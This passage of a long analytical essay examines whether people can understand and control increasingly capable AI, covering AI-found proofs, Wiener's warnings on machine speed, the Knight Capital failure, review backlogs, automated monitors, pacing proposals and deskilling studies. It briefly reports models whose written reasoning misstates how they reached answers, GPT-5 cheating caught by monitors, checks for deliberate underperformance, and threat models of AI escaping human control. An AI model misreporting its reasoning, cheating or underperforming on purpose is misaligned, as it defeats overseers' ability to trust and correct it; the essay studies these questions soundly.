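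Alpöge did know the general route. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces much of the note he published with the code. In the note, he describes the proof as a descendant of an older argument by Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where functions take the place of ordinary numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge had the idea of carrying over some tricks from a simpler problem, and Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with an extremely long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him from about that point.

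Others then tried to fill in the details. Within two days Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of the whole proof in about 76,000 lines, along with a 300,000-line edition for readers. Rubinstein's group ran the shorter edition through six kernels, and all six accepted it.

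At ten seconds a line, a person could read the short edition in a little over five weeks. The lines are presumably denser, and reading them is not the same as understanding them. Even so, within five days the proof became short enough for a determined specialist to read in a reasonable time, which no one could have done before. The original length was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the ideas. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a human author skips obvious steps and cites centuries of published work, whereas a formal proof has to include every step and can build only on the small part of mathematics already in Lean. Claude needed about 30,000 smaller theorems to formalise Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians had understood for decades.

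Three other results from 2026 in the same area of number theory give some idea of how long an explanation takes.

| Result | Announced | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line | August | A new proof by November, using methods from older papers |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis: the zeros are never more than 3/8 from the line | 6 October | Specialists had worked through the proof by 19 October |
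| Landau–Siegel zeros, a troublesome kind of zero in related functions, do not exist | Early October | A three-page proof by 5 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Partial accounts by 30 November, with some steps on trust |

OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed no new concepts. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed, so the people best placed to explain it already knew much of what was in it. Within weeks, Radziwiłł said he could summarise the 49-page paper's argument in half a page. The August result, which Alpöge and Ralph Furman obtained with Claude, is similar. Ye then proved it again from the work of earlier mathematicians in *Zeros of the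 Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026), and asked whether somebody could have combined their methods 26 years earlier.

How quickly a result can be explained therefore seems to depend on whether people already have the concepts, as it did with the queen and rook. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis may take longer to explain for this reason. Jonathan Keating of Oxford saw familiar ideas in the earlier proof but, at least at first glance, something completely different in Alpöge's, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

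These are also some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and experts dropped other work to study them. OpenAI released 377 results on one day in October, and it is unlikely that each will attract an expert like Radziwiłł.

AI systems can help explain proofs as well as find them. Ben Green of Oxford arrived at a particularly elegant proof about Landau–Siegel zeros through conversations with an OpenAI model, and claimed no human originality for it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to work out the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. This is a reasonable way to learn mathematics because Kerr can test each explanation against the theorem, whether or not it describes how the AI found the proof.

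*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that people need an explanation even when a theorem is certain, because without understanding they cannot work out what they need to know next. Cohn considers an impenetrable solution barely progress at all. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, adds that the slow human route has valuable side effects, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. People who struggle with a problem build up expertise and learn which approaches fail, which they would not do if they simply received a finished proof.

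But Cohn's argument is about progress in mathematics, while the argument from dependence is about control. An unexplained theorem is no more of a threat to control than Thompson's table until somebody applies it.

### Applying a theorem and checking a calculation

At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data that are expected to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results, and the proof-checking program Lean had checked the proofs. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice methods, but the fourth describes a new attack. Cryptographers had to apply theorems that were unfamiliar to them.

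Lean could certify that the attack works on the mathematical problem in the theorem, but not what the attack meant for the standards that governments and companies were already adopting. To work that out, people had to compare the problem in the theorem with the ones that protect real messages, and judge how far someone might extend the attack. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) concluded that the attack did not break the main US standards, but expected it to improve. That forecast depends on understanding why the attack works, because a certificate for one attack contains no information about how much better the next one could be.

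Most of science has no kernel that can check a result. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave AI models fifty unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and marked the final answers against solutions by human experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of those answers were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

An answer key stops being a reliable test when the machine makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote it. Suppose a key is wrong in 6 per cent of cases and a model in 2 per cent, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree in at most

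0.06 + 0.02 − 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0788

or about 8 per cent of cases. In roughly three quarters of these the model is right and the key is wrong. An examiner who always trusted the key would mark down a good answer three times for every bad one caught.

The physicists could still do some of the checking, however. Confirming a mistake that somebody else has pointed out is much easier than finding one in a long calculation, so people can keep checking machines for some time after they stop being better than the machines at the work. Checking is more likely to fail when the answer key and the model make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to give anyone a reason to look.

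### Code that people steer

Alpöge's proof is also a huge piece of AI-written software. It has nearly three times as much code as a Boeing 787 runs on, by Superinteressante's comparison, and probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. People can trust it without reading it because they know exactly what it is supposed to prove.

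Ordinary software rarely comes with such a statement. Lean could check that a payroll program meets a specification, but somebody would first have to write down everything the program should do, including how to pay an employee who changes country mid-month. That specification could be long enough to contain mistakes itself. Most programmers rely on tests, which show only that a program works in the cases tested. A program with 60 on/off settings has 2⁶⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 36 million years.

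Programmers have always had this problem, and they dealt with it partly by knowing how their code worked. AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. The company said in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

That figure shows that people are still heavily involved, but it is weak evidence of how much they understand. An engineer who rewrites half of a change has steered it, but so has one who asks for a page to load faster and approves whatever comes back. To learn how well engineers follow the code, a company could ask them to predict how a change will behave in an unusual case, or to find a planted fault. The remaining 12 per cent of changes, which went through without either kind of human involvement, may well have been the simplest ones, for which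 nobody needs to understand much.

People can read code, unlike a neural network's weights. If engineers lose track of AI-written code, it is probably because there is too much of it and it changes too quickly. More readers or slower changes would help with that, but would not make a neural network easier to read.

### The models that produce the proofs and the code

Researchers can explain a few things a model does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model, using components that each respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. They then traced which components influenced which others to produce the answer.

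The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total as somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave the answer, 95. Nobody had programmed this method, and it isn't the one children learn at school.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and adding the tens. The answer was right and the method it described works, but the model had not used that method.

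This small result meets both parts of the definition of understanding, because it explains why the answer is right and suggests how the model might fail. If the estimate is off, the total should have the correct last digit but be wrong by ten, like 85 or 105. Somebody could test that prediction.

The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of what the model was doing. Making sense of a prompt a few dozen words long could take hours, and Alpöge and Claude worked together for months. No interpretability method comes close to explaining how Claude found the right length for a chain of theta lifts. Barez and colleagues judged that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do, and that still seems right.

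Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it is much quicker than tracing components, and it often helps people spot a mistake or a bad plan. But researchers have repeatedly found that models leave out things that influenced their answers, or give reasons that played no part. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence about what a model is doing, but far from a complete record. Kerr can ignore this problem when he asks about a proof, because he has the theorem to check against, but an engineer who asks a model why it deleted a file has much less to go on.

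### Have people always relied on what they don't understand?

One objection to worrying about this is that people already rely on things they don't understand. Almost nobody who takes an antibiotic could explain the evidence for it, and most people who board an aeroplane know little about aerodynamics. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if Anna has good reasons to think that Ben has good reasons to believe something, it can be rational for Anna to believe it too, even if she never sees Ben's reasons and could not follow them if she did. It may even be irrational for her to insist on making up her own mind.

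Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper whose 99 authors reported a measurement that none of them could have made alone, so each had to trust the others' work. Perhaps no single person had all the evidence for the result, but it would be odd to say that nobody knew it.

People usually reply that chains of trust like these end with a human expert who can explain the claim, answer questions about it, and be replaced by another expert if the answers are bad. When the chain ends with a machine that nobody understands, Anna may still have evidence that the machine is reliable, but there is no one like Ben who has his own reasons for believing the claim.

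The reply exaggerates how well mathematicians can check one another's work. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked specialists in formalising mathematics to check one of his proofs by computer because no one else knew the area well enough to vouch for it, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Six months later they told him it was correct. Thomas Hales also turned to a machine to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Referees had spent years reviewing the proof but could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Both men could explain their work, but that did not give others good enough grounds to believe it.

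Being able to question an expert doesn't always help either. Shinichi Mochizuki has published what he says is a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn, assuming for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, says that other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully and that Mochizuki has not been able to explain it to them. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a rival 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The argument also relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it assumed what it was supposed to prove.

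In late November, people should have trusted the 17 million lines that nobody could explain over the proof that its human author could explain. Formal checking weakens the reply here because it gives people excellent grounds for believing a proof without relying on anyone's understanding of it. It also makes the machines easier to replace. Mathematicians who lose confidence in one kernel can use another, and Rubinstein has published his scripts so that anybody can repeat his checks. The theorem no longer depends on Claude, and its proof would remain even if Anthropic deleted the model.

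A hospital that deletes its cancer system has no such thing to fall back on, because the system has to give a new answer for every patient and none comes with a proof. Nobody can state in a few lines of code what a tumour looks like on a scan. The same is true of most of what people ask of AI, from diagnosing a patient to designing a payroll system. People then have to rely on the machine's record or on someone who understands the work, and a record is a poor guide to cases unlike the ones it covers.

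Experts can often recognise an unfamiliar case. A radiologist may say that she has never seen a shadow like this one and ask a colleague who trained elsewhere and makes different mistakes. A second copy of the same model would repeat the first one's error, and a rival company's model might share it if both learned from much the same material. Under Hardwig's argument, people are justified in trusting an expert only when they have good reasons to think the expert has good reasons. If a model has no proof checker, people have to find those reasons some other way before they act on its answer.

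## Why human correction can come too late

Checking a machine's work takes time, and the machine may act before anyone has finished. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), focused on this problem in a 1960 article in *Science*. He was responding to the view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. If that were true, its makers could step in at any moment and change what it was doing.

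Wiener conceded that it may be impossible in principle to build a machine whose behaviour people will never understand. But understanding it could take them longer than the machine takes to do its work, perhaps by years or generations. Speed and precision at a single task are enough for this, even if the machine is no more intelligent than they are. By the time people work out what it did, their criticism can be correct but too late to be useful. He compared them to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can react.

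Wiener's evidence that machines can outdo their makers was a checkers program, which he later attributed to A. L. Samuel of IBM in *God and Golem, Inc*. A program of this kind scores each possible move using a weighted sum of features of the position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. From time to time it stops playing, goes through past games, and looks for weights that fit the winning games better. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the machine could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

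Arthur Samuel couldn't foresee his checkers program's moves, but he could switch it off whenever he liked, and nothing depended on who won. The program shows that a designer can lose to his own machine, but it doesn't show that the loss is dangerous.

### Bottles and lost balance

Wiener's bottle factory is a better example of the danger. The owner programs it for maximum productivity, and it fills his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. He goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine does exactly what he asked, and he could have stopped it at any time in those six months. A bottle factory is slow enough that he could have avoided bankruptcy by checking the warehouses once a week.

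Wiener compared this kind of failure to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and the nerves that move them may be sound, but the patient no longer receives signals about where the limbs are and whether the body is about to fall. The patient cannot stand, because standing requires a person to feel a slight lean and correct it before it becomes a fall. Stronger legs would not help, because the failure is in the sensing part of the control loop.

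Wiener's most extreme example was nuclear war. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. The designers would have to use war games instead, and the machine might find a way to win on points that destroyed the country it was meant to defend. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine because it acts too quickly and irrevocably, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

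### Adding up the delays

Suppose a machine does damage at a steady rate r until somebody stops it. The damage before the stop is

D = r × (n + d + a)

where n is the time people take to notice the problem, d the time they take to decide what to do, and a the time they take to do it. If the bottle factory wastes $5,000 a day and the owner notices after 180 days, he has lost $900,000 before he even begins to decide. A factory ten times as fast would lose as much in 18 days. To keep the damage the same, people have to become faster in proportion to the machine.

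An instant off switch reduces only a to zero, so it helps little if n is six months. The formula holds only if the rate stays constant and the damage ends when the machine stops. Neither condition was fully met in one of the best-documented failures of an automated system.

On 1 August 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a technician installing new code a few days earlier had missed one of Knight's eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the part of the function that counted how many shares had already been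 bought or sold, and nobody had tested the function since. The setting that turned on the new code on seven servers therefore turned on the old code on the eighth, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In 45 minutes the program turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up having bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or on average

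$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute

This rate is only an average, since part of the loss depended on what happened to the positions afterwards. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

Knight had a chance to notice the problem before it did any damage. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, starting at 8.01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool also lagged when trading was heavy.

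Staff then had to decide what to do without guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team looked for the cause while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the damage.

Knight's program was not intelligent, and people had written every line of it. Its engineers could presumably have explained the fault completely by that evening. This supports Wiener's claim that speed alone can make understanding come too late. But to stop the fault, Knight's staff only needed to disconnect the program, and they could look for the cause afterwards.

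The case also suggests that simple automatic checks could help. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. The SEC also pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it. Both controls work because people can decide in advance what number would be too high.

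### Reviewing the work of AI models

Much of what AI models now produce has no such number. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how much they can do with what it calls a time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve like this one:

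p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time a person needs to do it, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at 90 per cent of three-hour tasks.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The model may finish much sooner. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, an hour would have grown to about 32 hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,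 2026) concluded that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Imagine a company whose models have a horizon of 27 hours and which gives them ten tasks of that length a day. If reviewing each result takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the work, the company needs

10 × 27 × 0.1 = 27 hours of review a day

Reviewing the ten results takes more work than three people can do in eight-hour days. When tasks are at the limit of the models' ability, about half of the results will be wrong, so the reviewers can't just skim them for an occasional slip. If the tasks double in length every four months, the company will need 27 reviewers in a year.

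If the company hires only three people, they fall behind by three hours of work every day, and after a hundred working days the backlog is 300 hours. A new result then waits twelve and a half working days before anyone looks at it. If the company uses the results in the meantime, that wait becomes part of n, the time it takes to notice a problem. Checking only a sample also delays detection. If one task in a hundred contains a certain fault and the company reviews one task a day, it will take a hundred days on average to find the fault.

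The example depends on the assumed figure of one-tenth. A proof checker can bring that figure close to zero, but it could be one or more for a result that nobody can assess without redoing the work. The horizon is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real, messy work.

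The longest horizons also come from the tasks that need people least, since a computer can often check the answers. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. So for now, companies have less reason to give models the work that takes people longest to review. The queue for human review will become a serious problem if models get better at this work faster than people find ways to check it.

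Measuring what AI models can do already takes longer as the models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of a test with fifty tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Automated monitors

Companies can use other AI models to check a model. In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that it was probably not underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). An AI monitor can read everything as it happens, which could cut the time to notice a problem from weeks to seconds.

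But people still have to decide what to do about its warnings. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches nine of those ten, and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. It raises about

9 + 1,000 = 1,009 alarms a day

and more than 99 per cent of them are false. At two minutes each, staff would spend over 33 hours a day reading them. The company could have the monitor block every flagged action automatically, as Knight could have done with its $2 million limit. That would remove most of the delay, at the price of a thousand needless interruptions a day.

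The company also has to know that the monitor catches nine harmful actions in ten. It can plant faults and count how many the monitor finds, and METR was working on ways to measure this, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). But people can only plant faults they have thought of. A comparison of orders in and orders out is easy to trust because anyone can see what it would miss, but a monitor that can judge a week of programming is probably about as hard to understand as the model that did the programming.

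According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak believes that AI monitoring could keep people in control, but his plan also needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

### Deliberate delays

If people can't speed up, they can make the machine wait. A bank that holds large transfers for a day can cancel a fraudulent one before the money leaves. With a hold of length w, the damage falls to

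D = r × (n + d + a − w)

and to nothing if w is longer than the three delays together. This seems to be the most direct answer to Wiener, because he was worried about actions that are both fast and irrevocable, and a hold keeps them revocable for longer.

A hold is useless where results are needed immediately, as they were for Knight's customers or would be in a missile defence system. It also works only while reviewers keep up. If the company with three reviewers held every result for ten working days, it would be safe at first, but the backlog would pass ten days on the eightieth working day. From then on, results would go into use before anyone had read them.

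### Slowing the development of AI

Another possibility is to slow the improvement of the models themselves, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began to argue for in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies should limit how fast they advance AI so that efforts to prevent its risks can keep up. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

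One of his reasons was that AI now helps to build its successors. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. As each model arrives sooner, people have less time to check it before it starts work on the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully assess the estimate.

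At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

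If horizons double every four months, they grow by about 8 per cent in 14 days, 40 per cent in 60 and two thirds in 90. METR's investigation took 77 days. An inquiry of that length could be finished during a 90-day wait, but not during a 60-day wait or the 14-day wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping human control, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for. Both totals overstate the delay, because companies could keep using their older models for research during each wait.

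Häggström wants companies to stop, whatever their competitors do. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects it to bring great benefits, and believes companies can build it safely.

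Others doubt that anyone could enforce a wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to begin training, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Amodei would address this by placing outside evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have so far not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

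The political obstacles may be larger. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Legislatures are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A law to limit the pace of AI development could therefore come too late.

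A waiting period would not immediately help the company with three reviewers, because the wait applies only to research on better models. The company could use the newest model for everything else from the first day.

### Aguirre's "control inversion"

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people who build superintelligent AI would end up under its control, partly because it would be faster than they are. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues draw on this point in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which lists ways that control can fail. They write that when events move too fast for people to react, people may have to act on predictions instead, and their predictions of a complex AI system may be poor.

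A radio signal from Mars often takes longer to reach Earth than a spacecraft takes to land on Mars, so engineers can't correct anything during the descent. They can still land spacecraft successfully because they understand the machine well enough to prepare it for what will happen. If people can predict when a system will fail, they can correct many of the problems before they turn it on. Wiener's argument is therefore strongest for machines that are hard to understand as well as fast.

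Speed also matters if the machine is working against its controllers, because the side that observes and responds faster has the advantage. Aguirre's larger claim is that the machine comes to direct the people. Wiener made a version of this claim in 1960, when he suggested that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. But the slave's advantage was understanding his master, which didn't require speed. Knight's program could have traded a thousand times faster without gaining any influence over the staff's decisions.

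## How relying on machines wears away human skill

Disconnecting a fast machine is enough only if somebody can do its work afterwards. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes away the practice people need to do that work. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated everything they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed.

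An operator who runs a plant by hand every day can bring the process smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments. One who has spent a year only watching is likely to overshoot, correct too far the other way and set the process swinging. He can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from his own corrections. He also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because he usually takes over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

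The loss of skill can stay hidden for years, because the first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand and still know how. Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

### Skill, awareness and automation bias

An operator who has kept his skills may still make a bad decision because he doesn't know the current state of the plant. In the plants Bainbridge described, people who ran the process by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no such time. Half an hour with the instruments would help him, but it wouldn't help an operator who has forgotten how the plant works.

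Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, causes harm while the machine is running. A radiologist who accepts the hospital system's judgment every time it marks a scan as clear may still read scans well on her own. Switching the system off would end the harm from her automation bias but expose any loss of skill.

Bainbridge gave some reasons why people are poor at watching machines. Even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have to judge a computer that is there because it makes better decisions than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*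 (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 research review that found that automation bias affects experts too, and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

More recent experiments found something similar with AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, with a total of 1,372 participants. People answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. (In one of the original questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, not the ten that first comes to mind.) Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers varied whether its advice was right. Accurate advice raised people's scores, and faulty advice lowered their scores below what they were without AI. Consulting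 the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) contrasts it with deliberately handing a small task to a tool such as a spell-checker. The experiments are good evidence that people accept wrong answers they might have avoided alone, but they don't show a loss of skill, since the same people could presumably have worked out the answers without the assistant the next day.

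### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI system to spot growths, which was on for some days and off for others. They compared the examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after.

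Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier rate had continued, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

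It would be surprising if doctors with that much experience lost a fifth of their ability to find adenomas in three months, and there are other possible explanations for the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes the missing times and suspects that the two groups of patients differed in ways the statistical adjustments didn't capture.

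When doctors used the AI system, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If they had only become worse at working alone, using the system should have brought detection back to at least its old level. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

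*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
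|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning, but the trial can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

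The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. Doctors might recover from a lapse of attention within weeks, but a lost skill could take much longer to rebuild.

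*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a medical journal, describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. Unaided detection did not fall, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The research team included developers of the AI system, so an independent repeat would be useful. So far, one colonoscopy study has found a sign of lost skill and two have found none. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the Polish result a contested first signal and says research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way.

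### What pilots forget first

In a 2014 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept most of their ability to handle the controls. They were worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade. Gan and Gan cite an earlier review that found people generally lose mental skills faster than physical ones when they don't use them.

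If mental skills fade faster than physical ones, AI is likely to affect skills that people lose quickly, because it mostly takes over mental work. For example, a doctor who examines patients with a camera may still steer it well long after she has become worse at spotting problems in the images.

Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a precise landing approach flown by hand and found that recent flying predicted performance better than total experience did. But pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do it more often and also be better at it, so the comparison doesn't prove that practice made them better.

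### People who never learn the skill

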